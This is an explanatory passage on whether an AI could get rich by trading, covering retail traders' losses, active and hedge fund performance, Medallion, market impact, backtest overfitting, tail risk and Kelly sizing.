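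The New Indian Express' *Options trading dominating market, retail losses still high* (2026) reports that among Indian traders who had both winning and losing quarters, nearly 79% gained less in an average winning quarter than they lost in an average losing one. The cause could be psychological, with traders selling winners too early and holding on to losers. But the same pattern could appear simply because their trades lose money on average, which makes the gains smaller and the losses bigger.

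Experience didn't help either. In India, 87.8% of new traders and 87.7% of experienced ones lost money, and Chague and colleagues found no evidence that Brazil's day traders learned. The obvious explanation is that overconfident people keep trading when they should stop, but there may also have been little to learn, since practice doesn't tell a trader what the other side knows. An AI could at least add up its results after costs and quit, which would limit its losses but not make a profit. It might not quit, though, as some AI models have also traded too often when given money.

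The habitual losers in Taiwan lost 0.289% a day: 0.174% to commissions and tax, and 0.115% on the trades themselves. As a rough estimate, if all of the 0.115% was due to temperament, someone who traded a whole account this way every day would lose about 52% of it in a year. A perfectly calm trader with no information would still lose about 35%, just from the costs. This overstates the effect of temperament, since some of the 0.115% must have gone to better-informed traders. The estimate is also specific to Taiwan, which charged a 0.3% tax on every sale, and an AI could choose a market with lower trading costs.

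In India, less of individuals' losses came from trading costs and more went to the people they traded against. Costs made up only about 27% of what individuals lost. Even before costs, 82.1% of them lost money, so free trading would have kept fewer than six traders in a hundred from losing money.

Firms that used algorithms made 99% of the profits that foreign investors and firms trading with their own money earned there, although Patankar and Rath count a firm as algorithmic if it placed even one such order in the year. Calmness gives an AI an advantage over excitable people but not over other programs. Using software doesn't guarantee a profit either. Individuals whom the exchanges recorded as using algorithms lost about 517 billion rupees before costs over the two years, though many of them had probably written no algorithm and were on the list only because their broker's software had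 closed their positions at the end of the day.

An AI could try to avoid paying the spread by posting its own prices and waiting for others to accept them, as the dealer does, but it can still lose money to better-informed traders. Suppose it undercuts the dealer by offering to sell at 101. It will get plenty of buyers, but the asset is worth 102 on average when somebody wants to buy it, so the AI loses an average of 1 per sale. If the AI is also slow to update its prices, the fast firms in Aquilina and colleagues' study will trade with it whenever those prices are out of date.

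Intelligence seems to help investors a little. Barber and colleagues cite a Finnish study in which shares bought by high-IQ investors outperformed those bought by low-IQ investors by 0.044% a day in the days after purchase. They also cite an American study in which smart investors reliably beat less smart ones but didn't beat a passive benchmark after costs. These findings show that being smarter than most other investors isn't enough to beat the benchmark, but they don't set a limit for an AI, which might differ from people by much more than people differ from one another.

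Taiwan's top 500 day traders did much better than that. Their costs were as high as anyone's, and nearly two-thirds of their trades came from aggressive orders, so they weren't making money as patient dealers. Profitable day traders earned most in shares that are hard to value and around the time companies announced their results, which suggests they knew something or reacted to news before others did. Apart from past success, the best predictor of a day trader's profits was concentrating on a few shares, even though concentration only adds risk for someone who picks shares at random. Barber and colleagues think successful traders did this to get an information advantage in those shares. An AI might be able to follow thousands of companies as closely as these traders followed a few, but it would then be making money from specialised knowledge.

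## What skilled funds earn and why size limits it

Most professional fund managers do worse than an index fund, even though they have the training, data and working hours that most day traders lack. The best-known count is the SPIVA scorecard from S&P Dow Jones Indices, which has compared American funds with the company's own indexes since 2002. The company has an interest in the result because index funds pay to use those indexes. The scorecard compares funds that buy shares in large American companies with the S&P 500, an index of about 500 such companies.

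| Period | Large-company funds behind the S&P 500 |
|---|---|
| Six months to June 2026 | 67% |
| One year to December 2025 | 79% |
| Three years to December 2025 | 67% |
| Five years to December 2025 | 89% |
| Ten years to December 2025 | 86% |
| Twenty years to June 2025 | 91% |

The newest figure comes from *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026). It describes those six months as fairly good for active managers, because smaller companies rose faster than the S&P 500 and managers could buy some of them, but two-thirds still trailed the index. The figures for one to five years come from *SPIVA By the Numbers* (Edwards), the ten-year figure from *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard* (Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty), and the twenty-year figure from *SPIVA U.S. Scorecard Mid-Year 2025* (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2025). *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026) reports that a majority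 of large-company funds beat the index in only three of the past 25 years.

Clients whose managers trailed the index usually still made money, but a little less than the index would have earned them. Over the ten years to 2025, the S&P 500 returned 14.8% a year, and the average large-company account managed for institutions returned 13.5% before fees. Fees explain only part of the poor record, since 78% of large-company mutual funds trailed even before fees over the same period.

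That is consistent with Sharpe's arithmetic, by which the average active dollar earns the market's return before costs, because the scorecard counts funds rather than dollars. A fund with $5 million counts as much as one with $5 billion, and a fund that closes counts as a failure however well it did. Of the large-company funds that existed in mid-2005, only 35% were still running twenty years later, and about 9% had both survived and beaten the index. Someone who looked only at the survivors would think that 26% of funds beat the index.

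Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley argued in a 2026 working paper that the SPIVA scorecard is too harsh. They compared active funds with real index funds, which charge fees, weighted each fund by its assets, and counted closed funds' returns up to their closure. By their count, 55% of the money in American share funds trailed over twenty years, compared with 92% of the funds in SPIVA's count. The Investment Adviser Association's *Active Management Performs Much Better Than SPIVA U.S. Scorecard States* (2026) reports that 43% of the money came out ahead over the five years to 2024. The association represents investment advisers, and its Active Managers Council funded the study.

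Robin Powell, who writes for a company that sells index portfolios, accepts the comparison with real index funds but not the other two changes. Funds grow large after doing well, so weighting by assets can favour past winners, and an investor whose fund closes has to find another one, which may do worse. These are fair objections for an investor choosing a fund, but weighting by assets seems a reasonable way to judge how well professionals trade, since it shows how most of the money did. Even the more favourable method gives active management only about an even chance of beating an index fund.

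The research firm Morningstar found that 38% of active American share funds beat its benchmark of real index funds in the year to June 2026. In the hardest category, large companies with fast-growing profits, fewer than 1% of funds beat the benchmark over twenty years, according to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026*.

### How much skill mutual funds have

Some funds beat or trail the market because of luck. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tried to work out how much skill lies behind the results of 3,156 American share funds from 1984 to 2006. They calculated each fund's alpha and subtracted it from the fund's monthly returns. This gave them imaginary funds with the same ups and downs as the real ones but no alpha. They then drew 273 months at random, allowing repeats, and calculated the alpha each imaginary fund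 would appear to have over those months. They repeated this 10,000 times. The results show how good and how bad funds look through luck alone.

Fama and French scored each fund by dividing its alpha by the margin of error. After fees, the fund that beat 95% of the others scored 1.54, while luck alone would have produced 1.68. Near the bottom, the fund that beat 10% of the others scored −2.34, while luck would have produced −1.32. So real funds did worse than they would have if every manager had just enough skill to cover the costs. Before fees, the fund at the 95% mark scored 2.04, above the 1.68 expected from luck. Some managers seem to have skill, but their fees take most or all of the extra return it earns.

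The amount of skill is small. The results are consistent with funds' true alpha before fees averaging zero, with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points a year. About one fund in six would then have an alpha above 1.25%, and one in 44 an alpha above 2.5%, which is $250 a year on $10,000. Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance* reports that Fama and French expect low-cost index funds to do about as well as the top 3% of active funds.

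They may have underestimated the best managers. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, showed that the method can fail to detect skill even when some funds have large risk-adjusted returns. They also found that an earlier method, which had pointed to more skill, often detects it where none exists. Estimates of average performance are much less doubtful than estimates for the best and worst funds. The funds' asset-weighted alpha was about zero before fees and between −0.8% and −1.1% a year after them.

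### Hedge funds

Hedge funds pay their managers far more than mutual funds do, so one might expect them to attract the most skilled traders. A typical contract has given the manager about 2% of the assets each year and 20% of any profit.

Itzhak Ben-David, Justin Birru and Andrea Rossi (2020) found in *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees* that, over 22 years, investors kept 36 cents of every dollar the funds earned above the risk-free rate. The rest went on fees. Performance fees came to about half of the funds' combined profits, although the contracts set them at about a fifth. This happened because managers share gains but not losses. Suppose two funds each charge 20% of profits, and one makes $150 million while the other loses $50 million. The first manager takes $30 million and the second gives nothing back, so investors who own both pay 30% of their $100 million profit. Investors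 also tended to add money after good years and withdraw it after bad ones, and many funds closed before they had earned back their losses.

Those figures come from databases that funds join voluntarily, which usually makes hedge funds look better than they are. If ten funds start with their founders' own money, the three with the best results might join a database two years later to attract clients. The database then adds their first two years to its records, but the other seven funds never appear. A failing fund can also stop reporting before its worst months. Burton Malkiel and Atanu Saha (2005) estimated that leaving out dead funds, by itself, added more than four percentage points a year to the average return.

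The databases are also biased in the other direction. Daniel Barth and colleagues (2020), in *The Hedge Fund Industry Is Bigger (and Has Performed Better) Than You Think*, used confidential filings to American regulators and found that funds outside the public databases had higher returns than funds inside them. A fund that already has all the money it can use has no reason to advertise itself in a database. The databases therefore probably overstate the returns of ordinary hedge funds and omit some of the best funds.

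### Why investors' returns can hide a manager's skill

In *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004), Jonathan Berk and Richard Green explained how a skilled manager's clients could end up with no more than the market's return. In their model, investors judge managers by past returns and give more money to those who seem good. A bigger fund has to place bigger orders or invest in its second-best ideas, so its advantage shrinks. Investors keep adding money until they no longer expect the fund to beat its benchmark.

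Suppose a manager can beat the benchmark by 5% a year with a tiny fund, loses one percentage point of that advantage for every $1 billion under management, and charges a 1% fee. Investors gain by adding money until the fund reaches $4 billion. At that size the manager beats the benchmark by 1%, or $40 million, which equals the fee. A weaker manager who starts with a 3% advantage ends up with $2 billion and fees of $20 million. Clients of both earn the benchmark return after fees, so the difference in skill affects only how much money each manager oversees and earns.

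In this example, a manager who charges 2.5% attracts $2.5 billion and collects $62.5 million, which is more than a larger fund with a lower fee would pay.

The model would explain why good results seldom last. Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues report in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* that only 4.5% of large-company funds with above-median returns stayed above the median in each of the next four years, up to 2025. Chance alone would give 6.25%. But good results would also seldom last if the funds had no skill to begin with.

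Fama and French reject most of the model's predictions about returns. The model predicts that investors will match the benchmark after fees, but they trail it by roughly the amount of the fees. The model also implies that active investors as a group beat the market before costs, which Sharpe's arithmetic allows only if somebody outside the group loses. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen (2015) replied with a different measure, multiplying each fund's return above comparable index funds by the fund's size. By this measure, the average mutual fund made about $3.2 million a year before fees.

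Berk and Green's main point holds despite the objections, because we can't judge a manager's skill from a fund's percentage return without also knowing the fund's size. Their claim that most managers have enough skill to cover their costs looks wrong. An AI trading for itself would have no clients sending it money, but its account would grow from its own profits, and its advantage would shrink as a growing fund's does.

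### Medallion, the great exception

Renaissance, the firm that made James Simons rich, runs a fund called Medallion, whose record is far better than any in the mutual-fund data. According to Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Medallion returned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees from 1988 to 2018. Its only losing year was 1989. Its fees rose to 5% of assets plus 44% of profits. Since the mid-2000s, nearly all of its investors have been current or former staff, so the fees mostly move money within the firm.

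Bradford Cornell (2020), in *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?*, calculated that Medallion's return before fees would have turned $100 into $399 million by the end of 2018. The same return would have turned $10,000 into about $40 billion. Nobody earned this, because Renaissance paid out the profits and kept the fund to about $10 billion in its later years. At 39% a year, $10 billion would have grown to about $270 billion in ten years, but the people best placed to judge whether Medallion could use that much money chose to take the profits out.

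Medallion had only a small edge on each trade. Zuckerman quotes Robert Mercer, who later co-led the firm, as saying that it was right 50.75% of the time. A trader who wins or loses $1 on each trade at those odds makes an average of 1.5 cents per trade. After 100 independent trades, the chance of being ahead is only about 52%. After 10,000 it is about 93%, and after a million a loss is almost impossible. The strategy is profitable only if trading costs much less than 1.5 cents per dollar at stake, which rules out an ordinary customer who pays the full bid-ask spread.

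Much of the rest of Medallion's return came from leverage. A US Senate investigation in 2014 found that Renaissance had used contracts with banks to hold positions worth up to about twenty times its own stake. If the fund's positions had averaged ten times its stake, it could have returned 66% by earning only about 7% on them after borrowing costs. A newcomer that discovered the same trades would not get such terms from a bank, and without them would earn a fraction of Medallion's return.

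Renaissance also manages funds for outsiders. These funds hold shares for longer and can take much more money, but their record is far more ordinary. In 2020 Medallion gained 76%, while the largest fund for outsiders lost about a fifth of its value. The funds had the same owners and research culture, so a difference in intelligence is unlikely to explain the gap. The most profitable trades were probably too small or too brief for the bigger funds. Even Medallion lost a lot of money in a few days of August 2007.

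### What trading firms have besides clever people

Some firms make even more by trading with their own money. Jane Street is mainly a dealer in shares, bonds and especially exchange-traded funds, which are funds whose shares trade like a company's. Its trading revenue was $20.5 billion in 2024, almost double the year before, and about $24 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Pay, technology and other running costs come out of that. It had roughly 3,000 employees in 2024, so it made nearly $7 million of revenue per employee that year.

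In Glosten and Milgrom's model, competition leaves dealers with no profit. Jane Street's revenue suggests that few rivals can do what it does at the same cost. Hiring good mathematicians is only part of the reason.

A dealer in exchange-traded funds has to know at every moment what the hundreds of assets inside a fund are worth, and buy or sell them before their prices change. The dealer needs live data from many exchanges, fast connections, agreements with banks and brokers, and enough capital to hold the assets. It also needs low fees, because a broker's charge of one cent per share would take at least half of a profit of one or two cents.

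The firm's own records may be the hardest part to copy. Public data show that a share rose after somebody bought it, but not which orders belonged to the same buyer or how far the price would have risen anyway. A firm that has placed millions of orders can compare its forecasts with the prices it got. Renaissance's staff called this gap "the Devil" and spent years learning to predict it. They had also been collecting and cleaning old price data since the 1980s, before most other traders thought it worth the trouble.

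Even at Renaissance, talent without such experience was not enough. By Zuckerman's account, Mercer and his colleague Peter Brown, both gifted computer scientists, built a share-trading system that did badly until a young programmer found that the code used a fixed, outdated value of the S&P 500 instead of the current one.

An AI could find a mistake like that much faster, write good trading software, and buy some of the data. It would still have to place orders with real money to learn how its own orders affect prices.

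### The square-root law

In the earlier example of company C, every 10,000 shares that the trader bought raised the price by $1. Real prices react more strongly to the first part of an order than to later parts. Traders and physicists who have studied large orders find that the cost per dollar traded is roughly

*Y*σ√(*Q*/*V*),

where *Q* is the size of the order, *V* is the value of the shares that change hands in a day, σ is the standard deviation of the share's daily returns, and *Y* is a number close to 1. This is the square-root law of market impact. An order four times as large costs twice as much per dollar, and so eight times as much in total.

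The square-root law fits many kinds of market. Yuki Sato and Kiyoshi Kanazawa (2025) tested it on eight years of Tokyo Stock Exchange records that show which account placed each order, and found that it held almost exactly for individual shares and for individual traders. Economists and physicists still disagree about why it holds.

Suppose a trader has an edge of 0.5% in a share with daily volatility of 2% and daily volume of $100 million, and *Y* is 1.

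| Order | Impact per dollar | Edge left over | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.02% | 0.48% | $48 |
| $1 million | 0.20% | 0.30% | $3,000 |
| $2.8 million | 0.33% | 0.17% | $4,600 |
| $4 million | 0.40% | 0.10% | $4,000 |
| $6.25 million | 0.50% | 0 | $0 |

The best order is about $2.8 million. To see why, write the edge as *e*. The expected profit is

*Q* × (*e* − *Y*σ√(*Q*/*V*)),

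and it is highest when the impact equals two-thirds of the edge. This fraction is the same for any edge, share or value of *Y*. Here two-thirds of 0.5% is 0.33%, which the impact reaches when the order is one thirty-sixth of the daily volume. The trader is left with about $4,600, and ordering more would reduce it. All of this is before the bid-ask spread and the cost of selling the shares again.

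Under this law, trading more slowly doesn't reduce the price impact. If the trader spreads the order over four days, four times as many shares change hands in that time, but the standard deviation of the share's return over the period doubles, and the two effects cancel. Meanwhile, other traders may learn the news behind the forecast.

A better forecast, on the other hand, is worth a great deal. The highest possible profit rises with the cube of the edge, because a trader with twice the edge can place an order four times as large and keep twice as much of each dollar. An edge of 1% in this share would be worth about $37,000 and an edge of 0.25% only about $580. The law therefore favours the most accurate forecaster in the market by a wide margin. It also means that when competition halves an edge, seven-eighths of the profit goes. (The $37,000 needs an order of 11% of the daily volume, where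 the law is less certain to hold.)

### Why a small stake can grow faster than a large one

With $10,000, market impact hardly matters. Suppose an AI finds one trade like the one above every day, puts its whole account into it and sells the next day. If we ignore bad luck and all costs except the impact of buying, $10,000 becomes about $33,000 in a year. The account takes about six years to reach $2.8 million, and from then on the AI makes the same $4,600 a day however large the account grows. That is about $1.2 million a year, or 42% of the account at first and a smaller share each year after that.

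An edge of 0.5% every day is a generous assumption, since Taiwan's 500 best day traders earned 0.379% a day after costs. An AI with that edge in a thousand stocks at once could make about $1.2 billion a year, but it would need $2.8 billion of capital and a thousand good forecasts a day that did not all fail together.

A small trader can also trade shares that large traders ignore. If a share's daily volume is $1 million instead of $100 million, the best order is about $28,000 and the profit is $46. That wouldn't pay for an hour of a professional's time, but it is useful to someone with a small account and free labour. These shares may also be priced less accurately. Before fees, 56% of funds that buy small companies trailed their benchmark over ten years, compared with 78% of those that buy large ones, according to Ganti and colleagues. But the spread on such shares is usually wider and can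 easily exceed the edge. A successful account also soon outgrows them, and at least one AI forecaster has already run out of profitable bets.

The comment describes an AI that makes 2% a day and turns $10,000 into $32 billion in three years. This is most believable in the first few months. By the end of the third year, the AI would have to make about $640 million every trading day. That adds up to $160 billion a year, nearly eight times what Jane Street took in during 2024.

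## Why it is hard to tell skill from luck

An account that really made 2% a day would soon leave little doubt about the trader's skill. Small advantages and disadvantages are much harder to detect. In the dealer example, an AI that was right 55% of the time lost an average of 1 per trade. It still gained 8 on more than half of its trades, so for a long time its results would look like a mixture of good and bad luck. It would need about 400 trades to be reasonably sure that it was losing money, which would take about 19 months at one trade a day or 33 years at one a month.

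### How long it takes to detect skill

Suppose a strategy beats the risk-free rate by an average of μ a year, and its yearly returns have a standard deviation of σ. Over *n* years good and bad luck partly cancel, so the average return has a standard error of only σ/√*n*. The t-statistic is the average divided by this standard error:

*t* = μ ÷ (σ/√*n*) = (μ/σ) × √*n*.

Since μ/σ is the annual Sharpe ratio, *t* equals the Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. Harvey and Liu (2015) use this relation in *Backtesting* to convert between the two. Researchers usually ask for a *t* of 2, because a strategy with no skill gets a *t* at least that far from zero, in either direction, only about 5% of the time.

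| Annual Sharpe ratio | Years to reach *t* = 2 | Years to reach *t* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | 144 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 2¼ |

It takes 25 years of results to show that even the index fund in the earlier example, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.40, earns more than a deposit. A small alpha can take far longer to detect. Company A had an alpha of 0.8%, and its returns, excluding the part that came from the whole market's moves, had a standard deviation of 24%. The alpha was one-thirtieth of the standard deviation, so the owner would need 3,600 years of results to reach a *t* of 2.

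These periods are too short to identify many skilled traders. After 16 years, traders with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 have an average *t* of 2, so about half of them fail a test that requires a *t* of about 2. They need about 31 years for a four-in-five chance of passing. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists ignoring this problem among five common errors in judging investment records. Reaching 99.9% confidence takes 43 years, according to *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019).

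A trader can tell skill from luck sooner by making more independent bets. At Medallion's odds, a $1 bet earns 1.5 cents on average with a standard deviation of about $1, so *t* reaches 2 after (2 ÷ 0.015)², or about 17,800 trades. A trader making a thousand trades a day would get there in 18 days, compared with 70 years at one a day. Looking at the account more often doesn't help, because ten years of daily figures show the ups and downs in more detail but add up to the same total return as ten yearly figures.

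Traders who hold positions for weeks get far less evidence. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) calculates that a strategy earning 1.25% per trade, with a standard deviation of 6%, needs 93 trades to distinguish its returns from luck, and one earning 0.5% needs 576. The researchers had 322 days of data on Chinese exchange-traded funds and a minimum holding period of 30 days, which allowed 13 trades at most.

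Trades that succeed and fail together aren't independent evidence of skill. The 29 funds in that study had an average correlation of about 0.5, so someone who bought all of them would learn roughly as much as from buying two unrelated funds. Shorting some funds against others would remove much of the movement they share.

The AI with an edge of 0.5% a day, in a share with a daily standard deviation of 2%, would have a Sharpe ratio of about 4 and could confirm its skill in about three months. An AI good enough to get rich quickly should therefore be able to confirm its skill quickly, if its results are a fair sample of what the strategy does. Results are often not a fair sample, because the trader picked the strategy for its good results or because the worst results haven't happened yet.

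### The best of many worthless strategies

Instead of waiting for new results, a trader can run a backtest, which simulates how a strategy would have done on past data. Problems arise when the trader runs many backtests and keeps the best one. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, worked out how good the best will look if none of the strategies has any merit. On one year of data, the Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. The highest of *N* independent ones is on average about

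(1 − γ) × *Z*⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ × *Z*⁻¹(1 − 1/(*eN*)),

where *Z*⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching point on a bell curve, γ is about 0.577 and *e* about 2.718. With *y* years of data, the result shrinks by a factor of √*y*.

| Worthless strategies tried | Best Sharpe ratio, 1 year of data | 4 years | 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
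| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The figures rise slowly with the number of strategies, so an exceptional strategy would stand out even among a million bad ones. But on four years of data, a merely good strategy, with a real Sharpe ratio of 1, will usually look worse than the best of a hundred worthless ones.

In another example, Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random daily prices, with nothing to predict, and searched for the best monthly trading rule. They searched thousands of combinations of which day of the month to trade, how long to hold, when to cut losses, and whether to go long or short. The best rule started on the 11th business day of each month and held for four days. It had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a test that ignored the search gave a less than 1% chance that its true Sharpe ratio was below zero.

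Combining signals can produce the same illusion, even if none are discarded. Suppose a trader takes ten random signals and reverses those that would have lost money, so that all ten would have made money in the past. If the signals are unrelated, the ten together will typically have a *t* of about 2.5, even though most look unimpressive alone. Novy-Marx (2015), in *Backtesting Strategies Based on Multiple Signals*, found that strategies built from several signals may need a *t* several times the usual threshold.

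A common precaution is to design a strategy on part of the data and test it on the rest. This works if the trader runs the test only once, but someone who tries twenty worthless strategies on the reserved data has a 64% chance of seeing at least one pass at the 5% level. With a language model, the reserved data may not be new, because the model may have learned in training what happened next.

The remedy is to count every attempt. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) reports 545 trials by the time its main strategies were evaluated on 139 days of results. The best of 545 worthless strategies would be expected to show a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 a day, or about 4 a year, by luck alone, and none of the paper's strategies came close. An AI that can test ideas easily will make many more attempts, so it will need stronger evidence that its best result isn't luck.

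Bailey and colleagues suspect that strategies with excellent backtests usually combine a real insight with some overfitting, or tailoring to chance patterns in past data. Such a strategy can still be dangerous, because someone who overestimates its returns is likely to borrow too much to trade it.

### Whether published patterns are real

Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016) applied the same reasoning to academic finance in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*. They catalogued 316 factors that researchers had used to explain why some shares return more than others, and assumed that many more had failed and gone unpublished. They argued that a new factor should need a *t*-statistic above 3.0, and that "most claimed research findings in financial economics are likely false."

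Harvey and Liu show how much weaker the evidence of skill becomes when a strategy is picked as the best of many. Luck alone would produce a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years less than once in a thousand tries. But if that strategy is the best of 200 independent ones, luck would produce a result that good about 15% of the time, and the evidence is no stronger than a Sharpe ratio of 0.32 from a single test.

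Other researchers think most published patterns are real. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, started from an earlier study in which only 35% of patterns had held up. With a longer sample, more patterns and somewhat different methods, they got 56%. Leaving out patterns that the original papers had never found significant raised this to 61%, and measuring alpha instead of raw returns raised it to 82%. They also got 82% using data from 93 countries. Kelly and Pedersen worked for AQR, an investment firm, but Andrew Chen of the Federal Reserve reached a similar conclusion in a different way.

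Chen (2021), in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, looked at 29,000 strategies that a computer had built from company accounts. If all of them were worthless, about 5% would have a *t* above 2, but 33% did. Luck can therefore explain at most 5/33, or 15%, of the significant results, and researchers with some theory to guide them should do at least as well as a blind search. A refined version of the argument lowers the limit to 9%. Chen also calculated that Harvey and colleagues' estimates imply a similar share of false findings. In Chen's view, they had treated "not significant" as if it meant "false", even though a real pattern can have a *t* of 2.5 and fail a threshold of 3.

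Chen's argument is convincing for patterns that predict which shares will do better than others. It also limits what we can conclude from the table of worthless strategies, because searching blindly is much less wasteful where real patterns are common. The evidence that anyone can predict the whole market is weaker. In *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, Chen and Zimmermann (2022) found that such forecasts replicate poorly, although they had only two large reviews to draw on.

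A real pattern may still be unprofitable to trade. Chen cites later work showing that published strategies have not been profitable in recent years after accounting for bid-ask spreads. *What Useful Alphas?* (2026) found that in large companies' shares after 2005, the median pattern returned about 0.07% a month before costs, or less than 1% a year.

### When markets change

Detecting skill takes even longer if the strategy's true Sharpe ratio changes. Suppose a strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 1 for 20 years, then stops working and has a Sharpe ratio of 0 for the next five. Its average over the whole record is still 0.8, and *t* is 0.8 × √25 = 4. A trader who backtests it on all 25 years will think it is excellent.

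A very long record can give a high *t* to a strategy that few people could bear to follow. Price Action Lab, a trader's blog, describes an S&P 500 strategy that had a *t* of 5.74 over a record going back to 1941, even though it lost 53% at one point and took 20 years to recover.

Using only recent data avoids relying on old market conditions but leaves less evidence. A trader whose strategy used to have a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years of flat results to be reasonably sure that it has got worse, or 16 years if the ratio used to be 0.5. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) points out that rivals copying a strategy, changes in the reward for taking risk, higher costs and chance can all produce similar falls in returns. This makes it hard to know how to respond, because the trader should keep going after bad luck but perhaps stop if rivals have copied the strategy.

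A physicist with too little data can often run another experiment, but Harvey and colleagues note that a real test of a financial pattern requires future data, which often takes years to arrive. An AI could get evidence sooner by trading much more often, but it would then need the low trading costs and fast connections of specialised firms.

### Records that look best just before they fail

Some strategies, such as selling insurance against market crashes, make a small profit almost every month and occasionally lose a huge amount. Suppose a trader with $10,000 collects $100 a month for a policy that pays out $12,000 in a crash. The trader thinks the chance of a crash is 0.5% a month, which would make the average payout $60 and the average profit $40. The real chance is 1%, so the average payout is $120 and the trader loses an average of $20 a month.

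The trader has a 55% chance of getting through five years without a crash. The account would then contain $16,000 after sixty profitable months in a row, and the Sharpe ratio would be very high because the profits hardly vary. But this record is weak evidence about the risk. Five years without a crash happen 74% of the time if the trader's estimate is right and 55% of the time if the real chance of a crash is 1% a month. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now be only about 57% sure that the trader is right. If the trader is impressed by the record and starts selling two policies a month, the next crash will cost $24,000, more than the account contains.

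Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, tested a similar strategy on real prices from 1992 to 1999. An imaginary fund called Capital Decimation Partners sold options that paid out if the S&P 500 fell by more than about 7%. The fund grew to 27 times its starting value, compared with 3.7 times for the index. It lost money in only 6 of 96 months and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.94, about twice the index's. Over eight years that gives a *t* of about 5.5, far above the threshold that Harvey and colleagues recommend, yet the strategy involved no forecasting. The fund lost 18% in August 1998 and another 16% in September, and a worse crash could have wiped it out.

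Real traders have sold options in this way and lost everything. Melin's *Short Options Strategy Claims Another Victim* describes the collapse of a strategy run by James Cordier, who had written a book on selling options. A lawyer for his clients said they had lost more than they invested.

A trader can also sell this kind of insurance without realising it. Lo showed that buying more of a share as its price falls, and selling as it rises, can produce the same pattern of gains and losses as selling an option. An AI that searches past data for high Sharpe ratios will tend to find such strategies if the data contain no crash. Statisticians can adjust a Sharpe ratio for lopsided returns, but this helps little when the large loss is missing from the record. Lo calculated that if an event happens in 5% of years, estimating its probability with a standard error of one percentage point would take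 475 years of data.

Diversification can fail in the same way. When Russia defaulted on its debt in 1998, many investments that had seemed unrelated suddenly fell together. In a model by Lo, two funds have a correlation of about 1% over their whole history but about 91% during a rare catastrophe. A trader who owned both would seem to have two independent bets until the catastrophe.

Selling insurance can still be a sound business. Reinsurance companies estimate how often each kind of disaster happens and hold reserves to pay for the damage. The trader with $10,000 had neither a good estimate nor enough money to cover the losses.

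How soon traders discover their ignorance therefore depends on what they don't know. Traders who deal with better-informed people lose a little on average each time, and can find this out from a few hundred results. Traders who have misjudged the chance of a crash, the positions of other traders or the behaviour of their own software may make steady profits for years and then lose them in days or minutes, as some successful funds did in August 2007. By then their positions are often larger than when they started, because the good years made them more confident.

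## How leverage and crowding ruin sound strategies

A trader can have a real edge and still lose nearly everything by betting too much on it. Suppose an account gains 10% one year and loses 10% the next. The average return is zero, but $100 has become $99. With swings of 20% it becomes $96, so doubling the swings quadruples the loss. Leverage makes the swings bigger, and beyond some point the extra loss from these swings outweighs the extra profit.

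### The cost of overestimating an edge

Suppose a strategy returns μ a year on average above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of σ, and the trader holds a position of *f* times their own capital. The account's long-run growth above the risk-free rate is then

*g* = *f*μ − *f*²σ²/2.

The first part is the average return, which rises in proportion to leverage, and the second is the damage from swings, which rises with the square of leverage. Growth is highest when *f* = μ/σ². Gamblers and investors call this the Kelly criterion, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. The mathematician Edward Thorp introduced it to blackjack and later applied it to investing.

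A trader who expects an excess return of 10% with a standard deviation of 20% should choose *f* = 0.10 ÷ 0.04 = 2.5. With $10,000 of savings, that means borrowing $15,000 to hold shares worth $25,000. If the trader is right, the account grows by 12.5% a year above the risk-free rate. If the true excess return is 5%, growth above the risk-free rate is 2.5 × 5% − 12.5% = 0. The strategy still beats a deposit, but over the long run the leveraged account typically does no better than one, while swinging by about 50% a year. With half the position, the account would have grown by 3.1% a year, also above the risk-free rate.

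The table shows growth above the risk-free rate for three sizes of position.

| Position | True excess return 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times capital | 3.1% | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| 2.5 times capital | 0 | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| 3.75 times capital | −9.4% | 9.4% | 28.1% |

If the estimate of 10% is right, betting half the ideal amount reduces growth by a quarter, and so does betting one and a half times the ideal amount. But if the edge is half what the trader thought, the larger bet steadily loses money. Thorp (2006) therefore advises betting less than the formula gives, and expects estimates of excess stock market returns to be too high more often than too low. Traders may have found their strategy by searching past data, and a strategy that works attracts other people's money, which lowers its return.

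The formula also shows that a trader can suffer large losses even when their estimate is correct. Measured against a risk-free deposit, a trader who takes the full Kelly position has a 50% chance of falling to half the starting capital at some point. Taking half that position reduces the chance to one in eight. A trader who takes the full position based on their estimate, but whose edge is half what they thought, is certain to fall that far eventually.

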